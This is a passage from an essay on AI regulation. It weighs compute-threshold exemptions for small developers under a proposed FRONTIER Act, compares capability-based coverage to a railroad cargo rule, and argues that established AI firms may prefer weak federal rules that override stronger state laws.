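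Exemptions address the objection about costs but put the public at some risk, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes much more efficient, dangerous models could take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and only Congress could bring their developers back under the law. The railroad rule handled this better by basing coverage on the cargo. An AI law could similarly cover any model that testing shows to have dangerous capabilities, although somebody would have to pay to test small developers' models.

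Large companies can also benefit from weak rules. The blogger Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes on the leaked draft, thinks Anthropic worries more that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone. A weak federal law that blocks stronger state laws would suit every established developer, including those that have never tried an expensive safeguard. The carmakers fought the airbag rule for years; they didn't ask for it to keep out small competitors. Their best result was a rule that most could meet with a $40 belt.
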